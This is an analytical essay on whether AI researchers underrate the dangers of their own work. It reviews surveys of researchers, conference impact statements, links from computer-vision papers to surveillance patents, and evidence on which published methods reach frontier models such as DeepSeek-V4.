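Average ratings were above the midpoint of 3 in ten of the 13 subfields, whereas people who exempted themselves would presumably give low ratings. The differences between subfields mostly make sense. For example, it is easier to see how a criminal would use a program that writes convincing messages than one that explains how a model works. The low rating for information extraction is more surprising, because a program that pulls names and events out of large amounts of text seems very useful for surveillance. But each subfield had so few people that one or two unusual answers could account for it.

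Even the individual answers would not show whether people exempt themselves, because a researcher might be right to rate the field as vulnerable and her own task as safe. Testing whether she favours herself would require her to compare her task with other tasks, not with the whole field.

A bigger difficulty in applying these results to catastrophe is that they concern other harms. Kaffee and colleagues sorted the harms that respondents named into nine categories, including surveillance, crime, censorship and plagiarism, but none covers human extinction, loss of control over AI or faster development of more capable systems. A survey about acceleration might rank the subfields differently. Machine learning for language processing, which got a middling 3.2 for misuse, might well come near the top, because a frontier laboratory could use a better training method for almost anything. The survey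 also ended before most people had used a capable chatbot, so respondents might rate the same tasks differently today.

The 48 respondents were probably more concerned than their colleagues. Talat (2022), in *Invitation to survey on potential harms and misuses of NLP*, told colleagues on a mailing list what the survey was about and that it would take about 20 minutes. People who find the subject tiresome would be unlikely to want to spend that long on it. Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but at least one person who finished the survey was unsympathetic, commenting "Please don't ruin science."

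A sample like this probably exaggerates how many researchers worry that their work will be misused. Yet almost a third of this fairly concerned group did nothing to prevent misuse, so the share among all language researchers is probably higher.

### Blaming the tool, the user or the neighbours

A later survey of language researchers covered a single subfield, text generation. The executive board of the Association for Computational Linguistics had asked each of its special interest groups about the harm their technology could do. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, put the question to the text generation group. Its mailing list had between 400 and 500 members, and 23 replied.

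Most of the researchers easily thought of harms. They mentioned disinformation, scams, impersonation, lost work for writers, fake scientific papers and patients who can no longer reach a human doctor. But they were describing the harms of text generation in general, and nobody had asked them which of these their own systems might contribute to.

Two of the 23 rejected the question. One saw nothing about misuse that was specific to text generation. The other called the question "ridiculous", since people can also find harmful uses for matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Van Miltenburg replied that academics are privileged to be paid to acquire and share knowledge, and should therefore consider how they influence society.

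That reply explains why researchers should think about harm, but the two critics raised a fair objection to the question. Someone could misuse any technology, hammers as well as language models, so asking only whether misuse is possible always gets the answer yes. It would be more useful to ask how much easier the research makes it to do harm. A hammer helps a burglar little more than a rock does, while a program that writes a personal message to each of a million victims may let a fraudster do much more than he could by hand. A researcher could still answer that her own program adds nothing to what fraudsters can do with the programs they already have.

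Another respondent attributed many of the problems to the rise of large language models, which make things up and use far more energy than older systems. Many people in this group still build programs that generate text from hand-written rules, partly because companies want reliable output. If the respondent was one of them, they were blaming other researchers' work rather than their own, perhaps correctly. Van Miltenburg collected no personal details, so nobody can check which kind of system the respondent worked on.

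The much larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues shows a similar tendency to worry about things other than one's own work. When researchers named the one thing that most worried them about AI, they could have written about their own research. The published categories include worries about technology companies (2.1%), irresponsible developers and users (3.0%), whether even experts understand AI (1.6%), and the way AI research is run (0.9%), but there is no category for the respondent's own research. Any answers of that kind must have been too rare to get one, or the team put them in another category.

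This is weak evidence that researchers exempt themselves, because one project among tens of thousands is unlikely to be anyone's greatest worry about AI, even if it adds to the danger. The answers about blame are harder to interpret, because the two thirds of respondents who held creators responsible may not have counted themselves as creators. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier report on the same survey, reports that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

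### Who should work on alignment?

Researchers who take the danger seriously could also work on alignment to address it. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and the risks of advanced systems. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, so they were less likely than Kaffee's volunteers to have a special interest in harm. Two thirds worked only in universities.

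Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. About 58% of those who gave an opinion accepted it at some point in the conversation. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, were less sceptical than those in computer vision and language processing. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train frontier models, so some of the researchers more willing to see a danger work on a method used to build those models. The groups were small, however, and a researcher can agree that future systems may be dangerous without agreeing that their own experiments lead to them.

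Of the 55 people who answered whether they would work on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would first have to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Gates was less likely to ask people who had dismissed the arguments or thought advanced AI would never arrive, to avoid annoying them, so the share among all 97 would probably have been lower.

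Some of the people who were not interested felt the problem was not theirs to address, because they had other interests, skills and duties. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first. Others said they were not at the forefront of such research and would not be a good fit.

The last reason resembles the claim that most research lies off the critical path, since both rest on the researcher's distance from the frontier. But someone too far from the frontier to make advanced AI safer may still make it more dangerous. The doctoral student who outlines liver tumours may know nothing about alignment and would need years of study to contribute to safety, yet she might invent a training method that a frontier laboratory could use without any further effort from her.

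Researchers may also decline to work on alignment whether or not they think their own research is dangerous, and even if they think alignment is important. These answers show that many researchers do not feel responsible for solving the problem, but Gates did not systematically ask whether they feel responsible for causing it.

Some of the researchers Gates's team interviewed may have brought up whether their own work is dangerous themselves. Eighty-three allowed the team to publish anonymous transcripts, which anyone could search for remarks on this. Having two readers classify the remarks separately would help, because one person did most of the classification for the existing analysis, and the team warns that it was somewhat haphazard.

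### What researchers say they would do

Researchers are much more likely to strongly oppose work on lethal autonomous weapons than on some other military uses of AI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a survey from September and October 2019. It was sent to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 replied. Each respondent considered two of three military uses, chosen at random, and said whether they would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on them. Among those asked about each use, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, compared with 20% for intelligence agencies' surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics.

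Researchers who were strongly or somewhat opposed then said what they would do if their own organisation took up the work. Of those opposed to work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on the project themselves, 42% would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% would do nothing. Among all researchers, including those who had not objected to such work, 31% would resign or threaten to, and 25% would speak out in the media or online.

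These answers allow a rare comparison of how the same people judge others' work and their own. A quarter of those who opposed other researchers working on autonomous weapons did not say they would avoid it themselves. This figure is best read as an upper limit on how many of the opponents would have been willing to do the work. Respondents were choosing from a list of protests, and someone who planned to resign or to get the whole project cancelled may not have also ticked the box for avoiding it.

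The results also show that a large share of researchers reject the idea that only users are responsible for what a technology does. Someone who accepted it would have no reason to refuse to build a weapon, since a soldier or commander would decide whether to use it. But a general training method, unlike a weapon, has no obvious harmful purpose. A researcher who would never work on an autonomous weapon might improve a delivery robot's vision system without hesitation, even though an arms company could use the same improvement.

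Stated intentions are weak evidence of what people will do. Someone who resigns may lose a salary, a visa or a research group, and ticking "resign" in a questionnaire carries no such risk. Most respondents worked in universities and could expect never to face the choice. "Resign or threaten to resign" also combines a drastic act with a much milder one, so the 31% could be mainly people who would threaten to leave and then stay. Refusing weapons work on principle may also have been easier in 2019, before the war in Ukraine changed many people's views of military technology.

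Researchers can also go further than they intended. Someone who has never thought of resigning may do it when a manager assigns the work, particularly if several colleagues refuse together. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, and a questionnaire on his first day might not have predicted it.

When Gates's team contacted interview participants again five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work, though that is still a lot for a single conversation.

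Zhang and colleagues also asked about a milder precaution. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that research institutions should review potentially harmful work before publishing it, including 20% who strongly agreed. Such a rule would apply to the respondents' own papers, so a majority were willing to let others check their judgement. Support might have been lower if a review had delayed a paper by six months. Yet 84% thought researchers should always share a general description of their methods, which is often enough for a skilled engineer to reproduce an idea.

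### How to ask the question directly

A better survey would ask each respondent to rate the danger of AI research as a whole, their subfield and their current project on the same scale. It would need to ask separately about deliberate misuse and about speeding up the arrival of dangerous systems, because someone who builds models to outline tumours may be right to worry about one and not the other. Half of the respondents should rate their own project first, since someone who has just called the field dangerous may feel pressure to sound consistent or may want to distance themselves from it.

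The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a survey of life scientists that offers a model for wording questions to machine-learning researchers about the dangers of their own work. The scientists belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and Online Ethics Center's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* dates the survey to 2007. The questionnaire briefly explained how terrorists might misuse biological research, then asked scientists about research they had conducted or managed themselves. The report also describes asking whether scientists do particular kinds of experiment, which avoids relying on their own idea of what is dangerous. An earlier committee had listed seven kinds that it thought needed review before anyone carried them out or published them.

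An AI version of that list could include methods that reduce the data or computing power needed to train a general model, and tools that let AI systems carry out research. A researcher has less room to flatter herself when answering a factual question, such as "Does your method work on problems other than the one you tested?", than when answering "Is your work dangerous?" Deciding what goes on the list is difficult because there is no agreement yet on which kinds of AI research would lead to a catastrophe.

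The survey would also have to distinguish researchers who exempt themselves from researchers whose work really is safer than most. To make this distinction possible, each respondent could estimate how many projects in the field are more dangerous than theirs and how many are less dangerous. If everyone judges correctly, the two totals across all respondents must be equal, because each pair of projects that differ in danger adds one to both. Comparing the average own-work rating with the rating for the field cannot separate the two groups, because a few projects may carry nearly all the risk.

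In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, ten are equally dangerous and 990 are harmless. If everyone answers correctly, the 990 researchers with harmless projects each count ten projects as more dangerous than their own, and the other ten researchers each count 990 as less dangerous, so both totals are 9,900. Now suppose those ten think their own projects are harmless but recognise the danger in the other nine. Each of them then counts nine projects as more dangerous and none as less dangerous. The "more dangerous" total rises to 9,990 and the "less dangerous" total falls to zero, although 990 of the 1,000 researchers have answered correctly.

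The test fails if the people on the dangerous projects do not reply. The 990 honest answers alone would give totals of 9,900 and zero, almost the same as if the ten had deceived themselves. A survey that reaches mainly universities could therefore make researchers appear to be in denial when it had only missed the frontier laboratories. The organisers would need to recruit enough frontier staff and weight each group by its size. Respondents would also give rough guesses, so only a fairly large difference between the totals would be meaningful.

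The totals could also be unequal because researchers exaggerate the danger of other people's work rather than underrate their own. To check, the organisers could ask researchers from other subfields to rate each project on the same scale, using a short description without names. These raters would know less about a project than the person running it, but their careers would not depend on the answer. If they gave the tumour project the same low rating as the student did, the accusers would struggle to attribute her answer to self-interest. If they consistently rated projects as more dangerous than the people running them did, the organisers could bring both groups together to find out what each knew that the other did not.

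Finally, each respondent could name an outcome that would make them change or stop their project, such as a frontier laboratory adopting their method. Surveying them again a year later could show whether this had happened and what they did.

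## How well researchers foresee harm from their own work

Even a well-designed survey can only show what researchers believe about their own work, and they may be wrong. A researcher's statement that her work is safe is evidence of its safety only if researchers doing dangerous work are less likely to say the same about theirs.

In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 projects are dangerous, so someone who calls every project safe is right 99% of the time but has no foresight. Suppose all 990 researchers with harmless projects call their work safe, and so do eight of the ten with dangerous projects. Eight of these 998 researchers are wrong, so learning that a researcher calls their project safe lowers the chance that it is dangerous from 1% to 0.8%. If only two of the ten had called their work safe, the chance would have fallen to 0.2% (2 out of 992).

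Because few researchers' work leads to harm, a record of harmless work is weak evidence of foresight. It matters more whether those few researchers can foresee the harm. Nobody can test this for catastrophes, so the evidence comes from smaller harms and from how scientists judge themselves in general.

### Favouring oneself

Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024), in *Bounded research ethicality*, surveyed researchers in every discipline. In autumn 2022, Sweden's statistics agency invited all 33,290 researchers and doctoral students employed at the country's state-funded universities, and 11,050 (33%) replied. Respondents read eight rules of good research practice, such as telling the truth about one's research and being open about methods, then rated how well they followed good practice compared with other researchers in their field. The scale ran from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "as much as other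 researchers".

About 44% of respondents rated themselves above their colleagues, 55% rated themselves the same, and fewer than 1% rated themselves below, for an average of 4.65. When respondents compared their field with other fields, 29% rated their own higher and 8% rated it lower, for an average of 4.31. On average, respondents in every broad area of research rated themselves above their colleagues and their field above others, and both differences were largest in medicine.

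Lopsided self-ratings don't prove self-flattery. Lindkvist and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Benoît and Dubra that perfectly rational people can produce them. Suppose half of all researchers are careful and never have a serious lapse, while the other half each have a 50% chance of one every year. After a year, three quarters of researchers have a clean record, and each of them can correctly conclude that they have a two-in-three chance of being careful. But the remaining quarter would know they were careless and should rate themselves below their colleagues, which almost nobody in Sweden did. Careless researchers may have ignored the invitation or not noticed their lapses. Otherwise, some self-flattery seems the most likely explanation.

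It is less clear how far this carries over to judgements of risk. Only one of the eight rules concerns harm, and it asks researchers to try to conduct their studies without hurting people, animals or the environment. A scientist can follow that rule even if someone else uses her results to cause serious harm. Lindkvist and colleagues also point out that people tend to favour themselves more when rating good qualities than bad ones. A question about danger might therefore have produced a smaller effect.

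On the other hand, a project's later effects are much harder to check than its record-keeping, so researchers have more room to guess in their own favour. The Swedish researchers also favoured themselves about twice as much as they favoured their fields, so machine-learning researchers who call their field dangerous might still be too generous to their own projects. The survey is a reason to trust a researcher's assurance of safety somewhat less, but not to assume that the work is dangerous.

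### What authors write when a conference asks

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement on the good and harm the work might do to society. This was unusually close to a survey of a whole field's researchers on whether their own work was dangerous. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers for *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). The statements averaged 169 words. In about 10% of papers, researchers effectively opted out, for instance by writing that the requirement did not apply, which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work. The rate was 25% for papers on theory and 2% for papers on applications.

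Authors wrote somewhat more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 words similar in meaning to "positive" and 3.6 similar to "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit, such as a use in hospitals, without any of these words. The emphasis on benefits isn't necessarily bias, because most of these papers may do more good than harm.

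Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read a sample of 300 statements. The most common concerns were bias (24%), reliability (21%) and privacy (19%), and some authors stated that their work had no negative impacts. Neither team lists catastrophe, or the faster arrival of dangerous systems, among its main themes.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, had by far the longest statement, at 4,337 words. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and this analysis was some authors' main contribution to the paper. Researchers close to the frontier can evidently analyse harm in detail when they assign staff to it. But the subjects that Ashurst and colleagues list do not include a race between companies to build more capable models, which may turn out to be GPT-3's most dangerous effect.

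In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper to the conference. Of those who had submitted, the vast majority spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside their team. Some respondents did not take the exercise seriously; one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others did not feel qualified to judge the impact of their work.

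That remark may be dismissive, but it could also be a fair description of asking a theorist to predict how other people will use a proof. More than three quarters of those who had submitted believed that reviewers ignored the statements. A thin statement can therefore come from ignorance, indifference, or a sensible decision to spend the time on something else.

NeurIPS dropped its requirement for impact statements after one year. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), the organisers then encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts, gave them a checklist, and allowed papers to be rejected on ethical grounds. ICML later asked for impact statements too, but offered authors with little to add a ready-made text, which *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) reproduces. An author who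 uses it acknowledges many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

The following examples show what answers to the NeurIPS checklist can look like, but not how common each kind is. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compares methods, reports no obvious or direct link to harm. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) reports that it discusses a benefit, discouraging researchers from fishing for significant results, and no negative effects.

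The third answer comes from *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a paper about models that pass information through the same layers repeatedly to reason for longer. In a single sentence, its authors called the impacts of their own work "negligible" but saw "clear potential negative impacts" in their field. They may well be right about their own work, since they were analysing how such models work and not trying to build a stronger one. But an explanation of how a method works often helps other people improve it.

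The wording of conference ethics rules makes it easy for researchers to overlook that their work could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. Under the NeurIPS checklist, researchers doing foundational work should point out any "direct path" to a negative application. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, they should make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with the work. But work usually speeds up dangerous systems indirectly, through what other researchers do next, so an author could follow both sets of rules conscientiously without considering whether a frontier laboratory might use the method.

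*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of one subfield, found that authors often failed to engage with the ethics of their own work. It argues that the long NeurIPS checklist makes ethics look like bureaucracy, and suggests that conferences collect ethics statements when authors register their abstracts, so that the statements are less of an afterthought.

### Promised benefits and later uses

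Authors can also defend risky work by promising benefits that may never arrive. In *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, Jackson and Scott (2026) call this "sidepromising", which they define as developing harmful technology while presenting it as morally good because of hypothetical benefits, and playing down or ignoring the harm.

Jackson and Scott's main example comes from robotics. The phrase "search and rescue" appeared in 155 papers at one leading conference over 20 years, and many researchers use it to explain why their work matters. But a drone that can find a lost hiker can also find someone hiding from soldiers, and Jackson and Scott think much of this research is more likely to serve surveillance or war. Other robots seem to be of little use to a rescue team. One is a four-centimetre cylinder that soldiers could fire from a grenade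 launcher, though its designers openly listed military reconnaissance among its purposes.

In machine learning, Jackson and Scott point to the 2014 paper by Bengio and others that introduced generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing artificial images. The paper did not discuss social effects. Eight years later, another team published a much better method and mentioned the harm that fake images do to women, but called it unclear how much its own kind of model added to that harm. Early researchers can therefore say that the harm is too remote to consider, and later ones can say that the technology already exists, so nobody has to accept much responsibility at any stage.

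This argument rests on selected examples, and Jackson and Scott describe it as work in progress. They did not measure how often promised benefits fail to materialize, and some of the 155 papers mention rescue only in passing. Their explanation is still plausible. Researchers need money from funders, who may want military or commercial results, and approval from colleagues, who want social good. So the people who know a technology best also have the most to lose by predicting its misuse. Jackson and Scott suspect that many researchers have convinced themselves of what they claim, and do not accuse them of lying.

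Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, came close to checking whether promises and predictions come true in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They linked more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at the field's leading conference to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of surveillance terms.

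Of the 664 papers from the 1990s that patents had cited, half had been cited by at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the share was 79% of 2,327 papers. The number of papers with this link to surveillance therefore rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. The link extended beyond a few specialists, since it held for most of the patent-cited papers in 69% of the subfields with enough papers to judge.

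These figures leave out papers that no patent cites. A patent can also cite a paper without using its method, and a company may list surveillance among many possible uses for a product it never builds. Even so, if a patent cited her paper, a computer-vision researcher of the 2010s who said that her work had nothing to do with surveillance would have been wrong roughly 80% of the time by this measure.

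The study does not show that researchers failed to foresee surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and recorded the uses that their authors described. Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), a press release for the version that *Nature* published that year, reports that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. Most of these researchers knew that their programs analysed people.

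They often didn't discuss what that meant. One paper was about classifying "objects" and did not mention humans in its text, but tiny labels in its first figure included "person" and "person sitting". Kalluri and colleagues see this as language that hides surveillance. It may also be ordinary technical shorthand, since the same program can often find both cars and pedestrians. Either way, the problem was that the use seemed too normal to discuss, and asking these researchers whether they had foreseen it would not reveal that.

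### Harm that nobody had thought of

Researchers can also miss a danger because it never occurs to them. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who use machine learning to discover drugs, admitted in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had never considered how someone might misuse their work. They had spent years trying to improve people's health and did not think their work was dangerous. One of them told an interviewer that people who go into chemistry learn about its misuse, but that machine learning has no equivalent training.

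The admission is believable because it embarrassed the people who made it. It is only one case, and other teams in the same position may have thought about misuse for years without writing about it. But it shows that researchers can be experts in a method without knowing its dangers, even when they work next to a field with a long history of weapons. Bengio said much the same about most of his own career.

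One survey gives some evidence of how much researchers know about catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, two thirds of them academics. About a third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) and 63% for instrumental convergence (the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off).

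Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more concerned. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research. Yet 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means many of them agreed without knowing the standard terms.

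Concern about the danger may lead to knowledge of it, rather than the other way round, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. Some of the correlations were also weak. The one between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Experts are often unfamiliar with terms from neighbouring specialties. For example, 41% of the respondents barely knew what a Markov random field is, although it is a standard idea in machine learning.

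Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, chosen at random from four. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. None of them changed people's opinions by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence against the idea that researchers would worry if they heard the argument, because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. About one in ten of those invited took part, and people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to do so.

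Life scientists have had longer to consider how their work could be misused. The National Academies' survey of American life scientists, published in 2009, came after decades of international law against biological weapons and eight years after someone sent anthrax to journalists and politicians. A minority of respondents said they had already changed their behaviour because they worried about misuse, for example by dropping a project, avoiding a collaboration or holding back results. Similarly, a minority of the language researchers surveyed by Kaffee and colleagues chose safer tasks.

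Biologists and machine-learning researchers are hard to compare precisely, because both samples were partly self-selected and the questions differed. But biologists could check their projects against a list of seven worrying kinds of experiment, while machine-learning researchers still have no such list.

### When the researcher is the better judge

Outsiders would not necessarily foresee harm better than researchers do. A doctoral student whose method outlines liver tumours knows whether it depends on the shape of a liver or would work on any image. Someone applying Kalluri's categories would probably put her paper in the same category as face recognition, data about human body parts, although it is hard to see how anyone could use her method to track a person.

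Outsiders who ask why the inventors of generative adversarial networks did not warn about fake pornography have the advantage of hindsight. The networks' first images were small and blurry, and most new methods of that period led nowhere. If every author had listed every conceivable misuse, readers would have missed the few important warnings among the thousands of others.

Critics can also read too much into innocent choices. Jackson and Scott examined training pictures for rescue drones and found people running, or apparently hiding under cars. They suggest that someone might run or hide because they fear the drone, but the makers of the collection may simply have wanted a variety of poses. Nobody can tell from the pictures alone, though the makers at least know what they intended.

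When a student says that her method works only on livers and so will do no harm, her claim about the method deserves a good deal of trust, because she has tested it and other people can repeat the test. Her conclusion that it will do no harm is a prediction about what strangers will do, and her knowledge of livers gives her no special insight into that. The prediction deserves about as much trust as the facts support, which is a lot if the method does work only on livers.

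### Bias and ignorance need different remedies

A researcher may call dangerous work safe because she lacks information, or because she has it but weighs it in her own favour. Outsiders may not be able to tell which, but one test would be to describe her project to her as if it were a rival's. If she rates the rival's version as more dangerous than her own, she is probably favouring herself. If she rates both as safe, either she doesn't know about the danger or there isn't any.

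Teaching is the obvious remedy for ignorance of possible harms. Of the researchers Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed, 92% said examples of impact statements would have helped them most, and many also wanted guidelines. Urbina's team might have considered misuse years earlier if a course had covered it. Such training is inexpensive, and honest researchers have little reason to resist it.

Teaching does much less about bias, and could make it worse, because researchers who want to find their work harmless will argue more persuasively once they have learned the vocabulary of risk. The remedy is to let people with less at stake make the judgement, or to reduce the penalty for an honest answer. For example, a conference could promise not to reject a paper merely because its author admits a risk. Jackson and Scott suggest telling reviewers not to take promised benefits at face value, and publishing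 "outcome reviews" that compare old promises with what happened. They also propose that publishers strike out or annotate a promise if the authors cannot show within a set time that it came true.

Independent reviewers do little to correct an author's ignorance if they know no more than the author does. Two machine-learning researchers who have never heard of instrumental convergence can review each other's papers impartially and both miss the same danger. Reviewers from outside the field might catch it, but they would need the author's help to understand the method.

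## How much research reaches the most capable systems

Researchers may be poor judges of their own work, but frontier laboratories build on published papers, so outsiders can check which ideas improve large models and which ones companies have used. If almost every paper goes unused, that seems to support researchers who say their work doesn't contribute to the most capable systems.

### The number of papers

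Scientists post papers on arXiv, usually before peer review. The site received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier and four times as many as in September 2016 (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). It then limited everyone to two submissions a month, but the October total still rose to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

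These totals cover every subject, including physics and mathematics. The site's list, *Authors and titles for September 2025*, has 14,257 entries in computer science, some of which belong mainly to other subjects. Machine learning is only part of computer science, so it probably accounted for several thousand papers that month. The monthly number must be higher now, since 闻乐 (2026), a Chinese technology journalist, reports that submissions to the site's AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

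Part of this growth comes from AI tools that make papers quicker to write. Moderators complain about thin papers and "salami papers", which split one piece of work into several. So the share of papers that anyone uses could fall even if companies use as much research as before.

### Retesting published improvements

Researchers have proposed many improvements to the transformer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried more than 40 of them at Google. They began with a transformer of 223 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), made one change at a time and kept the other settings fixed. They compared the versions on general language tasks and English-to-German translation.

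Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small, made the model bigger or slower, or had been developed in the same software the team used. Success in the same software is weaker evidence that a change works generally, because the improvement may depend on details of that software. The failures were probably not caused by mistakes in rebuilding the techniques, since the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the work, and all six who replied said it was correct.

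In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 newer changes and a model of 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each version on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Six changes raised the score by more than the usual variation between training runs, six lowered it, and seven made no clear difference. Only two of the six improvements passed a stricter statistical test, which allows for the chance that a few good results among so many comparisons are luck. At 3 billion parameters, all three training runs with one of those two changes failed.

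One success in 19 is probably an undercount. The team also successfully trained seven of the more promising changes and combinations at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the unchanged model. The best of them had looked unremarkable at the smaller size. The team ran each only once at the larger size, so their exact order means little, but it is unlikely that all seven won by chance.

An idea can also fail a retest and still be used. Hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information from one layer of a model to the next, did badly in Zhao's test at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion. Yet the Chinese company DeepSeek uses a modified form, from the paper *mHC* (2025), in its 2026 models. DeepSeek's engineers had also found the original version unstable, and they fixed it with a mathematical constraint that stops signals from growing as they pass through the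 layers. Zhao and colleagues had tested a simplified version without that constraint.

Both retests cover changes to the transformer, work that is much closer to frontier models than most machine-learning research. A similar test of research on fraud filters or tumour-outlining programs would presumably find far fewer ideas that help a chatbot. But neither team tested better training data or new kinds of reinforcement learning, where the success rate could be quite different.

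### Where the efficiency gains came from

Retests can show whether an idea helps, but not how much of the field's progress it accounts for. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT, investigated this for training efficiency in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Other researchers had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing power it then needed.

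Together, the tested improvements made training only 7.9 times as efficient, even counting the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design for processing text. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Most of the minor ones raised efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the transformer and to better advice, from 2022, on how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Both changes help more as computing budgets grow. The team extended its measured trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimates that, at that scale, the transformer made training 352 times as efficient, the better advice another 3.7 times, and everything else about 2.6 times. These gains multiply to about 3,360 (the rounded figures give slightly more).

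Because the gains multiply, the team uses logarithms to divide the credit. By this measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the two changes together account for 88%.

These percentages depend on a very long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is also 6.5 times as large as this total. Better data could explain the difference. So could many small improvements that the team didn't test, in which case more papers would share the credit.

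The analysis stops in 2023 and covers only training efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI that the later move to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much training compute, which would be another large gain from one change. They also cite a September 2026 podcast piece by Patel and Han titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If Patel and Han are right, much of the recent progress came from data, whose effect these experiments did not measure.

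The experiments also help explain why important research is hard to recognise early. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Someone with a small budget would have seen that the transformer was a very good idea, but not that the gain could reach a factor of 352. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas might look worse than existing methods in small experiments and only overtake them in large ones.

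### The origins of one model

Tracing where a capable model's components came from can show what kinds of research get used. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models in unusual detail, and anyone can download them. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek estimates that it is three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning.

The table lists twelve of its components and the work that introduced them. Choosing different components would change the proportions somewhat.

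| Component | What it does in the model | Introduced | Where its inventors mainly worked | What they were working on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | picks out relevant earlier text | 2014 | universities | machine translation |
| Residual connections | carry information past each layer | 2015 | Microsoft | image recognition |
| Transformer | provides the overall design | 2017 | Google | machine translation |
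| AdamW | adjusts some of the parameters in training | 2017 | University of Freiburg | image classification |
| RMS normalization | keeps internal values in a stable range | 2019 | universities of Edinburgh and Zurich | cheaper training |
| Multi-query attention | saves memory | 2019 | Google | faster text generation |
| Rotary position embedding | keeps track of word order | 2021 | Zhuiyi, a Chinese company | language models |
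| Hash routing | sends each token to one part of the model | 2021 | Facebook | larger language models |
| Multi-token prediction | trains the model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | Meta | language models |
| Hyper-connections | widen the residual connections | 2024 | ByteDance | language models |
| Muon | adjusts most of the parameters in training | 2024 | an informal group that included academics | faster training of small networks |
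| Group relative policy optimization | improves answers by trial and error | 2024 | DeepSeek | mathematical reasoning |

Companies produced eight of the twelve items in the table. That can reassure university researchers somewhat, but they produced the attention mechanism, which is arguably the most important item.

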